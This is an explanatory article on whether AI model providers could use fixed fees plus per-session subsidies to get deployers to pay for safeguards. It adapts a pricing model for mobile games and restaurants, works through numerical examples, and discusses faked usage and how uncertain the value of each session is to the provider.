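# Usage-linked subsidies from AI model providers to deployers who fund safeguards

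## Background: providers, deployers and two-part tariffs

A usage-linked subsidy is a payment or discount that grows with the use of a product. In the AI industry, a model provider, which trains an AI model and sells access to it, could give such a subsidy to a deployer, which builds a product on that model and serves the end users. A safeguard is anything a deployer pays for to reduce harm from its product, such as filters, human review, age checks or testing. Because part of the benefit goes to the provider and the public, the deployer may spend too little on safeguards. One possible remedy is for the provider to charge the deployer a fixed fee and then pay it an amount for each use.

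### Who supplies what

Many companies that offer an AI product did not train the model inside it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network in which "upstream" organisations provide inputs and "downstream" ones receive them. Its map draws on more than 13,000 public documents and contains about 9,700 organisations. A provider can also be a deployer and compete with the deployers it supplies. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot.

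The provider brings the general model and the computers that run it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* that the deployer brings data and expertise from its own trade. The deployer usually pays according to how much it uses the model. Neither could easily do the other's part. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). As an example of the deployer's work, Qian and colleagues mention CoCounsel, a legal assistant for which lawyers, domain experts and engineers spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions.

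In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of a travel agency with a customer service chatbot. A customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, and the chatbot replies with legal advice it isn't qualified to give. If the advice is wrong, the customer could cancel expecting a full refund and lose the fare.

The provider can help by training the model to be careful with legal questions in general, which benefits every deployer. But the provider does not have the agency's booking conditions, does not know which country's consumer law covers a given trip, and cannot pass a worried customer to the agency's staff. Only the agency can load the current conditions into the chatbot, pay a lawyer to check its answers about refunds, or test it on questions from the agency's own customers. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and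 colleagues (2025) list prompt guidelines and safe-mode settings among the layers that such user-facing firms add to a model.

Tsoy's model puts this difference into a formula. The safety data behind a deployer's product equals the deployer's own examples plus the provider's examples raised to a power between zero and one. If that power is one half (an invented value), 10,000 examples from the provider do as much for the agency as 100 of its own. The provider's examples are a poor substitute for the agency's, but they may still be worth collecting because they help every deployer at once.

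When a safeguard is missing, the customer bears the loss first. Whether the deployer then has to cover it depends on the law and on the customer's persistence. The nearest real case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still treated the ruling as the point at which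 companies' exposure became clear.

The Air Canada case shows how a deployer can be liable and still pay for only a fraction of the harm. Moffatt pursued the claim for over a year without a lawyer. If one misled customer in ten did the same, the airline would pay about $812 for every ten customers, who would together have lost about $6,500. The decision cannot settle how a deployer and a provider would split the damages, because no model provider appears in the case and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

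### Why the deployer spends too little

Suppose a lawyer's monthly check of the agency's chatbot costs $3,000. It saves the agency $2,000 in refunds and lost customers. It is also worth $1,200 to the provider, because customers who trust the chatbot use it more, and $1,500 to travellers, who avoid losses that they would never have recovered. The check is worth $4,700 in total, but the agency turns it down because it would lose $1,000 a month by paying for it.

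A payment of between $1,000 and $1,200 from the provider can fix this, leaving both companies and the travellers better off. If the provider's benefit were $600 instead of $1,200, the check would still be worth more than it costs, at $4,100 against $3,000, but the provider would no longer cover the $1,000 gap. Through a private deal, the two companies can draw on the provider's share of the benefit, but they have no way of collecting the travellers' share.

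Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, have a formal version of the same problem. A general-purpose developer and a specialist share the revenue from a product, while each pays the whole cost of its own safety work. In the simplest form of their model each unit of safety adds an amount *r* to revenue, and a specialist who adds *x* units pays *cx*². If the developer takes a share *δ* of revenue, the specialist maximises

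(1 − *δ*)*rx* − *cx*²,

and stops at *x* = (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*. The two firms together would do best at *x* = *r*/2*c*. With *r* = 100, *c* = 1 and a 30% share for the developer, the specialist adds 35 units where the pair would want 50, and their joint profit from this step is 2,275 instead of 2,500. The developer's share acts like a tax on the specialist's effort. So how the provider charges is itself part of the problem, which is one reason to look for a remedy in the price.

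Even the 50 units may be too few. The model assumes that safer products earn more, and neither firm in it accounts for harm to people who aren't paying. In practice, customers may not reward safety much because, as Qian and colleagues note, they cannot easily foresee how often a product will make things up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more broadly that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm is particularly hard to trace here because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users.

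However, in Tsoy's model several deployers compete, and each bears the cost of its own accidents. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It gains at their expense, so competition generally pushes deployers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, if two agencies sell trips that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to safety data, Tsoy's formulas give the following result. When the agencies do their own safety work, each ends up with about 15% more safety data than would maximise industry profit, but about 13% less than would maximise profits and consumers' gains from buying taken together. With three agencies and closer substitutes (0.8), this shortfall disappears.

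Underspending by deployers is likely for some safeguards and doubtful for others, depending on who bears the harm. In Tsoy's model, deployers spend to reduce accidents that cost them money through fines or lost reputation, and the main welfare measure excludes direct harm to customers. Including that harm does not always raise the ideal level of safety, because safer chatbots also sell more, and more use brings more accidents. An agency in a crowded market may well pay to prevent mistakes that its customers would notice and complain about, but competition gives it no reason to prevent mistakes that nobody traces back to it.

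### Fixed fees and per-unit charges

A two-part tariff combines a fixed fee with a charge for each unit used. If the per-unit charge is negative, the seller pays the buyer for each unit the buyer uses. Here are three invented monthly bills for the travel agency, each for 10,000 chatbot conversations.

| | Fixed fee only | Per-unit charge only | Fixed fee and negative per-unit charge |
|---|---|---|---|
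| Fixed fee | $1,000 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 conversations | at $0: $0 | at $0.10: $1,000 | at −$0.05: −$500 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The totals are equal, but the agency's incentives differ under each bill. Suppose it is considering a safeguard that would make customers trust the chatbot more and bring in 2,000 extra conversations. Under the first bill, the extra use does not change what the agency owes. Under the second, the agency owes the provider another $200, which makes the safeguard more expensive. Under the third, its bill falls by $100.

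Cutting the fixed fee in the third bill from $1,500 to $1,300 would leave the agency $200 better off, but the next conversation would still be worth five cents to it. In two-part pricing generally, the per-unit charge influences behaviour and the fixed fee divides the gains. Vettas (2011), in *Two-part tariffs*, states that the marginal charge, the price of one more unit, determines how many units the buyer takes. The fixed fee affects behaviour only when the buyer decides whether to sign, since a buyer will refuse if the fee is too high.

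Macmillan's *Figure 10.9 Two-Part Tariff* illustrates both parts with a textbook example, a mobile phone company that has no competitors and can provide data at a cost of $10 per gigabyte. If the company can charge only a single price, its best choice is $20, and it sells 3 gigabytes a month for a profit of $30. If it lowers the price to $10 and adds a fixed fee, it sells 6 gigabytes. With the straight-line demand that these numbers imply, those 6 gigabytes are worth $60 more to the customer than their price, so the company can set the fee as high as $60. That fee would leave the customer with none of the $15 benefit they had under the single price. A fee between $30 and $45 would leave both sides better off than under the single price. A customer who signs up uses 6 gigabytes whatever the fee.

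Walter Oi's *A Disneyland Dilemma* (1971) is the classic treatment of how an amusement park owner should charge. The owner could let people in free and charge for rides, or charge for admission and make the rides free. Oi concludes that if all visitors have the same tastes, the park should charge for each ride what one more ride costs it to provide, and make its profit on admission. If rides were priced higher, visitors would skip some that they valued above cost, and the park would lose the extra admission money it could have charged for those rides. Pricing is harder when tastes differ, because an admission fee that suits enthusiasts turns other people away. Disneyland used to sell ride tickets in grades from A to E, with E for the best rides. It later moved to a high admission fee with rides at essentially no charge.

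In Oi's park, the owner prices rides at cost and no lower, because the visitor's money is all the owner gets from a ride. The price can go lower if someone else also pays the park for each ride. If one more ride costs the park 4 cents and a sponsor pays it 10 cents per rider, the park gains 6 cents from each ride before charging the visitor. By the same reasoning, the ride price is then minus 6 cents, so the park pays visitors to ride and recovers the money through the entry fee.

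### A tariff from another industry

Yu, Iosifidis and colleagues (2019), in *Pricing for Collaboration Between Online Apps and Offline Venues*, worked out a tariff that combines a fixed fee with a payment per use. In their model, a mobile game charges a restaurant for a place on the game's map, then pays the restaurant for each player who visits. They chose a negative per-player charge because the restaurant pays for the Wi-Fi and phone chargers that keep people playing. Similarly, an AI deployer pays for safeguards that benefit the model provider. No published proposal or trial of this exact tariff for AI safeguards appears to exist.

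The resemblance is weaker for safeguards that reduce use. Better Wi-Fi brings in more players, so a payment per player rewards the restaurant for installing it. A lawyer's check on the travel agency's chatbot might also bring in more conversations if customers notice that the answers have become reliable. A filter that makes the chatbot decline legal questions could prevent more harm but would probably reduce use, and the agency would then lose subsidy by installing it. Which safeguards would such a tariff make worth funding?

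## A game that charges restaurants and pays them per player

The answer depends on what a payment per use rewards. This is easiest to see in the setting Yu and colleagues designed the tariff for, games such as Pokémon Go in which players walk to real places to collect items or fight battles. These games drain phone batteries and some use a lot of data, so a restaurant on the game's map can attract more players by offering chargers and faster Wi-Fi. Sprint, an American phone company, offered Pokémon Go players free charging stations in its stores.

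In *Market Your Venue with Mobile Applications*, an earlier presentation of the same work, Yu, Iosifidis and colleagues (2018) say the problem arises because the game company can show advertisements to everyone who plays at the restaurant, while the restaurant profits only from those who want its food. If a charger attracts ten players and two of them buy a meal, the restaurant profits from two meals and the game company earns advertising income from all ten players. But the restaurant pays for the whole charger, so, like the travel agency, it may spend too little.

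### The three stages

The model is a sequence of three decisions, and each party knows how those who decide later will respond.

1. The game company announces a fixed fee *l* and a charge per player *p*. Either can be negative.
2. The restaurant decides whether to accept a place on the map. If it does, it also decides how much to invest in equipment. It starts with an amount *I*₀ and adds *I*, at a cost of *k* per unit.
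3. Each of *N* users decides whether to stay away, visit without playing, or visit and play.

The last decision has to come first in the analysis, because the restaurant needs to know how many players its chargers will attract. A share *η* of the users like the restaurant's food and get a benefit *U* from eating there, while the rest get nothing from it. Travel costs range evenly from zero to a maximum *C*. When *n* people play at the restaurant, playing is worth this much to each of them:

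*V* + *θn* − *δn*/(*I*₀ + *I*).

*V* is the value of the game itself. The *θ* term is the benefit of having other players around. The *δ* term is the nuisance of sharing Wi-Fi and sockets with them, which shrinks as the restaurant adds equipment. A user visits if the benefits of eating and playing exceed the cost of the trip.

If the restaurant has enough equipment to attract people who come only for the game, the number of players is

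*n* = *N*(*ηU* + *V*)(*I*₀ + *I*) / [(*C* − *θN*)(*I*₀ + *I*) + *δN*].

More investment brings more players, with diminishing returns. With too little equipment, a restaurant's place on the map attracts no new customers, and some existing customers play while they eat.

The restaurant earns *b* from each customer who eats, so its profit is

*b* × customers − *kI* − *l* − *pn*.

The game company receives *l* + *pn* from the restaurant and earns *φn* from advertisements, where *φ* is its advertising income per player. More generally, *φ* is the side benefit per use, which is what one more use is worth to the seller apart from the buyer's payment, minus any cost of serving a player.

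### Why the subsidy equals the advertising income

Theorem 1 gives the tariff that earns the game company the most. The per-player charge is *p* = −*φ*, so the company pays the restaurant all the advertising income from each player. The fixed fee is the highest the restaurant will accept, given that subsidy. Yu and colleagues call this a charge-with-subsidy tariff.

To see why it works, add the two companies' profits together. The fee and the per-player payments cancel out, because what one company pays the other receives, and the joint gain is

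*b* × customers + *φn* − *kI*.

Now set *p* = −*φ* in the restaurant's own profit:

*b* × customers + *φn* − *kI* − *l*.

The two expressions differ only by the fee *l*, which does not depend on how much the restaurant invests, so the level of investment that is best for the restaurant is also best for the two companies together. A restaurant that cares only about its own profits will choose this level, because the subsidy makes the game company's profits part of the restaurant's.

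As in other two-part tariffs, the fee determines how the game company and the restaurant split the gain. The restaurant can refuse and go on serving its usual customers, so the company can raise the fee only until the restaurant is just willing to accept. The company passes on all its advertising income, so it keeps only the fee.

### A worked case

This example uses *N* = 200 users, *C* = 24, *U* = 3, *V* = 5, *I*₀ = 0.6, *k* = 3, *b* = 1, *η* = 0.2, *θ* = 0.05, *φ* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.3. These values are within the range Yu and colleagues use in their simulations, and the money amounts are in no particular currency.

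Without a place on the map, the restaurant has 5 customers and earns 5. If it accepts a place, each extra player drawn by better equipment has a one-in-five chance of wanting the food, so is worth 0.2 to the restaurant. The same player is worth 0.4 to the game company.

Without a subsidy, investment at the restaurant's starting level of equipment would attract about 14.4 players per unit, which is worth 2.87 to the restaurant. A unit costs 3, so the restaurant buys nothing, and about 10 people play.

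With a subsidy of 0.4, an extra player is worth 0.6 to the restaurant, and the same investment now brings in 8.6 per unit. The restaurant keeps buying until another unit would attract only five more players, who at 0.6 each just cover its cost of 3. By then it has invested about 3.4, and about 39 people play.

The formulas give these results for four levels of subsidy, each with the highest fee the restaurant would accept:

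| Subsidy per player | Investment | Players | Fixed fee | Total subsidy | Advertising income | Game company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.96 | 0 | 3.93 | 4.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.88 | 29.3 | 5.09 | 5.86 | 11.72 | 10.95 |
| 0.4 | 3.40 | 38.6 | 11.97 | 15.44 | 15.44 | 11.97 |
| 0.6 | 4.68 | 44.1 | 20.29 | 26.49 | 17.66 | 11.46 |

The game company's revenue is highest at 0.4, as Theorem 1 requires. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 attracts another 5.5 players, who are worth 3.3 to the two companies together, but the equipment that attracts them costs 3.8.

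At a subsidy of 0.4, the restaurant earns 11.72 from customers and 15.44 in subsidies, then pays 10.19 for equipment and 11.97 as the fee, which leaves it with 5, the same amount it began with.

A subsidy below about 0.009 per player leads to no investment. At the starting level of equipment, investing is profitable only if an extra player is worth at least about 0.209 to the restaurant, which already earns 0.2 per player. The company pays this small subsidy on the ten players who would have come anyway, and gets the money back through a slightly higher fee.

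This threshold is tiny only because the restaurant was already close to investing. If crowding were worse, with *δ* at 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.115, and if it were mild, with *δ* at 0.1, the restaurant would invest 0.73 without any subsidy. If *δ* were 0.3 again but the restaurant had no equipment to start with, the threshold would be about 0.063. Just above that threshold, the restaurant's investment would jump from nothing to about 1.2, because the first few chargers would only serve customers who were coming for the food anyway, and it takes a larger purchase to attract new ones.

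### Paying for players or paying for chargers

The game company could also get more chargers by helping restaurants pay for them, but this would earn it no more than the charge-with-subsidy tariff. Theorem 2 shows that the same is true of every tariff that depends on whether the restaurant accepts, how much it invests, how many people eat there or how many play.

In the worked case, no tariff can bring the company more than 11.97, which it already gets by paying the restaurant per player. Under any tariff, the company's revenue equals the joint gain minus what the restaurant keeps. The joint gain can't exceed 16.97, and the restaurant must keep at least 5, because it could earn that much by refusing the deal.

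The company could do equally well by paying for chargers instead. In the worked case, it could refund two thirds of the restaurant's spending on equipment and charge a fixed fee of 3.32. The restaurant would again invest 3.4, and the company would again earn 11.97. But the company would have to check the restaurant's invoices and make sure the chargers were working and available to players. Under the per-player tariff, it only has to count players, because their number reflects the investment. If the restaurant bought chargers and left them in a cupboard, it would attract no extra players and receive no extra subsidy.

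Paying per player may have another advantage because it leaves the choice of equipment to the restaurant. The model has only one kind of equipment, but a real restaurant has to choose between Wi-Fi, chargers and air conditioning, and it probably knows better than the game company which of these its visitors lack.

The tariff is best for the game company and maximises the two companies' combined gain, but not the total gain of everyone involved. In the worked case, the benefit of playing at the restaurant rises from 0.58 to 4.03 per player as equipment improves, and neither company collects any of it. Counting the players' benefit would raise the ideal investment above 3.4. The players are in the same position as the travellers in the chatbot example.

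### Uncertain income and bargaining

So far the game company knows exactly what a player is worth to it. In practice it may find out only later, for example if advertisers pay according to how often players click. Theorem 3 covers this case. A company that cares only about its average revenue should set the subsidy equal to the average value of *φ*. A risk-averse company, which would give up some average revenue to avoid a bad outcome, should choose a subsidy between the lowest possible value of *φ* and the average. It then has to accept a lower fixed fee, because the deal is worth less to the restaurant.

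Suppose that *φ* in the worked case is equally likely to turn out to be 0.2 or 0.6. The company ends up with 4.25 or 19.69 if it promises a subsidy of 0.4, and with 5.09 or 16.81 if it promises 0.2. The smaller subsidy lowers the average from 11.97 to 10.95 but raises the worse outcome from 4.25 to 5.09. A large subsidy is risky because the company may lose money on each player, and the subsidy itself increases the number of players.

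Theorem 4 drops the assumption that the game company can dictate terms. The two sides bargain, and a number *γ* between 0 and 1 measures the company's bargaining power. The subsidy is still *φ*, and the fixed fee becomes *γ* times the highest fee the restaurant would accept. In the worked case, if the two sides are equally strong, the fee falls from 11.97 to 5.99 and the restaurant's profit rises from 5 to 10.99. The restaurant still invests 3.4, and the same 39 people play. A stronger restaurant gets a larger share of the gain, but both sides still want the gain to be as large as possible.

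### Simulations

Yu and colleagues compare their tariff with two simpler ones: a fixed fee alone, which they associate with Snapchat, and a per-player charge alone, which they associate with Pokémon Go. They set each at the level that would earn the game company the most.

Their tariff raises the game company's revenue by 36% over the best per-player charge when players don't care whether others are present (*θ* = 0), and by 58% when *θ* is 0.05. In the second case, a popular location attracts many players, so the restaurant would pay a lot to be on the map. A fixed fee can collect this money without affecting the restaurant's decisions, while a high per-player charge would discourage investment. When advertising income is high (*φ* = 1.7), the tariff raises revenue by 39% over the best per-player charge and 51% over the best fixed fee.

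The advantage over a fixed fee also depends on crowding. Calculated from the formulas, it is 4.4 in the model's units when *δ* is 0.1, 7.1 when *δ* is 0.3 and 3.4 when *δ* is 0.5. Extra equipment makes little difference to players when crowding is mild, and even a lot of it doesn't solve the problem when crowding is severe.

The simulated per-player charge differs from the one Pokémon Go used because it can be negative. At *φ* = 1.7, the best per-player tariff is itself a subsidy of about 0.22, so the 39% gain mostly measures what a fixed fee adds to a subsidy. If the charge could not fall below zero, the gain would be about 62%. In the worked case, too, the company would do best with a subsidy if it had no fixed fee. That subsidy would be roughly 0.13 and would earn the company about 6.5 instead of 12.0. The company would limit the subsidy because it would have no other way to recover the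 money.

The model also implies that when advertising income is low, a popular restaurant can be a less profitable partner for the game company than a less popular one. A popular restaurant already has many visitors, and once it is on the map, those visitors take up Wi-Fi and sockets that could have served new players. In one simulation, the company's revenue falls as the share of users who like the food rises from 34% to 49%.

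### Survey and actual prices

The evidence from real players is more limited. Yu and colleagues surveyed 103 Pokémon Go players in North America, Europe and Asia, most of them aged 18 to 30. About 81% said better facilities at sponsored locations might improve their experience. Wi-Fi was the most popular choice (77%), followed by air conditioning (46%) and chargers (41%). Sixty-four percent said having other players nearby would improve the game, and 59% said Wi-Fi speed would affect their experience.

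These answers support the model's basic assumptions that equipment matters, players like company and crowding bothers them. They don't measure how many more people would visit a restaurant with ten extra chargers, which determines whether a subsidy pays for itself. People who say Wi-Fi might improve a game also may not walk across town for it. The researchers did not test the tariff with a real game or restaurant, so all the percentage gains come from the model.

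Pokémon Go actually charged sponsors for each visitor rather than paying them. PYMNTS's *Niantic Charges Pokémon GO Sponsors Up To 50 Cents Per Visitor* quotes Niantic, the company behind the game, as saying that sponsors spent less than $0.50 per daily unique visit. McDonald's had 3,000 sponsored restaurants in Japan, each of which attracted up to 2,000 players a day by one estimate. At the top price, a restaurant with that many players would have owed Niantic about $1,000 a day. If it installed better Wi-Fi and drew in another 100 players, it would have owed about $50 more, whether or not they bought anything.

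In the model, a positive per-player charge is never the best choice. Even a game that earns nothing from its players' visits (*φ* is zero) should charge a fixed fee and nothing for additional players. Niantic may have had reasons that the model leaves out. According to Game Developer, its founder, John Hanke, regarded sponsored locations as a better business model for games than selling items to players. A price per visit may also have been easier to sell, since a sponsor who pays a large fixed fee risks few players turning up. Niantic did use fixed charges elsewhere. It describes a sponsorship programme, now closed to applications, with subscription fees for additional locations.

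### Assumptions behind the result

The model has one game company and one restaurant, which stands for a chain whose branches are too far apart to compete. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rival games would complicate matters, because their players could use the same chargers. One game company would then be paying for equipment that also helped its competitors. Apart from this, the tariff depends on five assumptions that are reasonable for a restaurant but could fail for an AI deployer:

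1. Investment raises use. The subsidy rewards chargers only because chargers attract players. If the restaurant hired a guard to keep players safe in the car park, it would receive nothing extra unless more people came to play as a result.

2. The game company counts the users itself. Players use its app, so it doesn't have to rely on the restaurant's figures, even though the restaurant would gain from exaggerating them.

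3. A user must physically turn up. In the model every player bears the cost of a trip, and the restaurant has no way to collect subsidies by faking use.

4. Only the restaurant invests. The quality of the game, *V*, is fixed, and the game company has nothing left to do once it has announced the tariff. This matters because the company passes on all its advertising income and so gains nothing from an extra player.

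5. The game company knows the restaurant's costs. It can set the subsidy from its own advertising income alone, but to set the highest acceptable fee it also needs to know what equipment costs the restaurant and how much the restaurant earns from customers. If equipment cost 4 per unit instead of 3 in the worked case, the restaurant would pay at most 9.2 and would turn down a fee of 12.

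## The same tariff applied to API access

A deployer usually reaches a model through the provider's API, a programming interface that lets the deployer's software send text to the model and receive the reply. Providers generally charge for this access by the token, a short piece of text. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses three made-up price levels that fall within the commercial range of September 2026. The most expensive model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $30 per million it writes, and the cheapest costs $0.20 and $1.20. If the model reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,000 during a traveller's session with the agency's chatbot, the agency pays 5 cents with the most expensive model and 0.2 cents with the cheapest.

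The game company's tariff would replace this charge with a payment, but API access differs from a mobile game in the seller's source of revenue and the cost of each use.

### From players to sessions

| Game | API access |
|---|---|
| Game company | Model provider |
| Restaurant | Deployer |
| Chargers and Wi-Fi | Safeguards |
| One player's visit | One session with the deployer's product |
| Advertising income per player (*φ*) | Side benefit per use (*φ*) |
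| Cost of supporting a player, treated as negligible | Serving cost per use (*ξ*) |

The first four rows carry over easily. The fifth is harder, because the game company's advertisers pay it for every player, whatever the restaurant does, but a provider that sells API access earns mainly what the deployer pays. That payment only moves money from one company to the other, so *φ* includes only the provider's other gains from a session. In the last row, *ξ* is the cost of running the model for one more session, which is rarely small enough to ignore.

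Suppose the deployer spends *I* on safeguards and its product then has *y* sessions. Each session earns it a margin *m* before it pays the provider. The provider charges a fixed fee *l* and an amount *p* per session. The two profits are

provider: *l* + *py* + *φy* − *ξy*

deployer: *my* − *I* − *l* − *py*,

and together they make

(*m* + *φ* − *ξ*)*y* − *I*.

One more session is worth *m* − *p* to the deployer and *m* + *φ* − *ξ* to the two companies together. The deployer will choose the safeguard spending that is best for both if these amounts are equal, which requires

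*p* = *ξ* − *φ*.

Yu and colleagues note that if a game has a real cost of supporting each player, *φ* − *ξ* can replace *φ* and the rest of their analysis still holds.

With serving costs included, the charge no longer has to be negative. The provider should pay the deployer for each session only if *φ* is larger than *ξ*. If *φ* is positive but smaller than *ξ*, the deployer pays less than the serving cost, so the "subsidy" is a discount. If *φ* is zero, the price equals the serving cost, as it does for the rides in Oi's amusement park.

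### The travel agency's sessions

To put numbers on this, suppose the agency's chatbot has

*y* = 100 + 40√*I*

sessions a month, with *y* in thousands of sessions and *I* in thousands of dollars. The formula and all the values that go with it are invented. Without safeguards, the chatbot has 100,000 sessions. The first $1,000 a month adds 40,000, because customers come to trust the answers, and it takes $4,000 to add 80,000. The agency's margin is $0.10 per session and the serving cost is $0.05, about the price of a session on the dearest model above. Actual serving costs are presumably lower than prices.

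At a charge of *p*, the agency's best choice is √*I* = 20(0.10 − *p*). The table gives the results for two values of *φ*, with spending and gains in thousands of dollars a month:

| Charge per session | Safeguard spending | Sessions (thousands) | Joint gain if *φ* = $0.15 | Joint gain if *φ* = $0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1 | 140 | 27 | 10.2 |
| $0.02 | 2.56 | 164 | 30.24 | 10.56 |
| $0 | 4 | 180 | 32 | 10.4 |
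| −$0.05 | 9 | 220 | 35 | 8.6 |
| −$0.10 | 16 | 260 | 36 | 4.8 |

When a session is worth 15 cents to the provider, the best charge is −$0.10. Compared with pricing at serving cost, this charge raises safeguard spending from $1,000 to $16,000 and the joint gain from $27,000 to $36,000. When a session is worth 3 cents, the best charge is +$0.02, which improves on pricing at serving cost by only $360 a month, hardly enough to cover the cost of negotiating a special contract.

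The fixed fee again determines how the two companies split the gain. If the agency could otherwise buy access at 5 cents a session with no fee, it would earn $6,000, and the provider's side benefit would be $21,000. Under the charge of −$0.10, the provider's profit equals the fee, and any fee between $21,000 and $30,000 leaves both companies better off.

But the provider loses $14,000 a month in cash, because it collects a $25,000 fee and spends $26,000 on subsidies and $13,000 on computing. The tariff is profitable only because of a $39,000 side benefit. Unlike the game company's advertising income, this benefit would come as data or goodwill, and the provider would have to rely on its own estimate of their value.

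Without a fixed fee, the provider would have no reason to offer this price. If it could charge only per session, its best price would be 6.25 cents, which is above serving cost even though each session brings it another 15 cents in side benefits. In the restaurant example, the game company did best with a small subsidy even without a fee. But here 100,000 sessions would occur even without safeguards, and the provider would lose more by lowering the price on all of them than it would gain from the extra sessions. A provider that charges more than its costs may therefore still value use highly.

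### What one more session could be worth

The most obvious candidate for *φ* is data. If the agency lets the provider keep and train on its customers' conversations, the provider can learn where the model gives wrong or annoying answers. Some providers already give credits or free tokens in exchange for this permission.

Evidence suggests that such data can improve a model. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it and can release an improved version several times a day. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar cycle for a chat model, in which developers log millions of real conversations and select high-quality samples for the next round of training.

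The improvement is less dependable elsewhere. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of chat logs for feedback that users give in passing, such as requests for clarification. Training on the content of this feedback improved a model's answers to short questions written by people, but not to longer and more complex ones.

These results concern whole bodies of data and don't give a dollar value for a conversation, while the tariff depends on the value of one more session. That value can be far from the average. Suppose what the provider learns from the agency's first 100,000 sessions each month is worth 20 cents a session, and what it learns from the rest is worth 3 cents a session. At 164,000 sessions, the average is about 13 cents. A provider that used the average for *φ* would pay the agency about 8 cents a session when it should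 charge 2 cents, because each session that a safeguard adds is worth only 3 cents. The selection in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that many conversations are of little use for training, though a new kind of customer or question could still be valuable.

Reputation is another candidate. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a provider that gains from accurate answers as well as from the price. Its payoff from a request is

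(*p* − *ρ*)*T* + *αQ* − *βt*,

where *T* is the number of tokens billed, *ρ* the cost of each, *Q* the probability of a correct answer and *t* the waiting time. The weight *α* stands for effects such as keeping users and earning a good name. This is close to *φ*, but the provider earns it on accuracy, so a thousand sessions with a chatbot that misquotes the cancellation terms would do little for its reputation and might damage it. Gundogan and colleagues assume that *α* is positive and don't estimate it from provider data. They also rule out negative prices from the start.

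Avoided liability fits the formula worst. A safeguard may well save the provider from lawsuits, but each additional session usually adds to the provider's risk of being sued. If one session in 10,000 led to a claim that cost the provider $200, *φ* would fall by 2 cents. A safeguard saves money by making each session safer, and a payment based on the number of sessions does not reflect that.

A provider therefore knows much less about its *φ* than a game company knows about its advertising income, so Yu and colleagues' result on uncertain income applies directly. If *φ* is equally likely to be zero or 30 cents, a provider that cares only about the average should charge −10 cents, while a risk-averse one should charge a price between that and the 5-cent serving cost.

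Caution makes sense here because underestimating *φ* in this example still produces a larger joint gain than pricing at cost, while overestimating it can produce a smaller one. If the provider believes *φ* is 3 cents when it is really 15, it charges 2 cents, and the joint gain is $30,240 instead of $36,000. If it believes *φ* is 15 cents when it is really 3, the gain falls to $4,800, less than half of what pricing at cost would have produced. With a fee of $30,000, the provider would lose $1,200 a month in that case.

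### Faked use

Sessions are easier to generate than restaurant visits because a script can open them, while a player has to walk to the restaurant. A program that started a conversation with the chatbot every ten seconds would produce about 259,000 sessions in a 30-day month, roughly as many as the agency's real customers would open at the best tariff. At a charge of −$0.10 per session, the agency would collect about $25,900. The provider would pay that, plus about $13,000 for computing, and learn nothing from the conversations. Its loss would exceed any fee the agency would have accepted.

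Capping the number of subsidised sessions would limit the loss but would not restore the incentive. Suppose the provider subsidises at most 260,000 sessions, the number it hopes for. An honest agency would spend $16,000 on safeguards and earn $36,000 before the fee. A dishonest one would spend $4,000, get 180,000 real sessions, fake the other 80,000 and earn $40,000. It spends no more than that on safeguards because it will collect the whole subsidy anyway, so an extra real session earns it only the 10-cent margin. The agency invests exactly as much as it would if sessions were free, and the provider also pays for the subsidy and the wasted computing.

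In *Nonlinear Pricing with Under-Utilization*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2022) study the general form of this problem. In their model, a seller of a digital product profits from real usage, for example through advertising or data, but can't tell how much of a buyer's usage is real. A buyer who has paid for ten hours on a website may spend six there and leave a bot running for the other four. The seller would like to pay people to use the product more, but they would take the money and let the bot do the extra hours.

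Corrao and colleagues' real-world example is AllAdvantage, a company that paid people to keep an advertising banner on their screens while they browsed the web. The *New York Times* covered it hopefully in July 1999. Users soon found simple ways to automate their browsing, and advertisers refused to pay for it. A year later, *Wired* ran the headline "It Pays to Cheat, Not to Surf".

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the seller's best response. Each buyer's use is the smaller of two amounts: what the seller would choose for them if it could verify use, and what they would choose themselves if the product were free. When the second amount is smaller, an additional unit is free. In one numerical example, where use runs from 0 to 1, the total price rises until a buyer's use reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. If the seller could verify use, the total price would fall after 0.5, and the heaviest user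 would pay nothing.

Under Proposition 2, the price of another unit is zero where the income from extra use outweighs the information rent, the profit that buyers with high demand keep because the seller can't tell them from the others. When serving costs exceed the side benefit, the seller charges for every unit, as sellers of physical goods normally do. The floor at zero therefore matters only when *φ* is larger than *ξ*, which is exactly when the tariff would otherwise have become a payment. If *φ* is 3 cents and the best charge is 2 cents, for example, the floor makes no difference.

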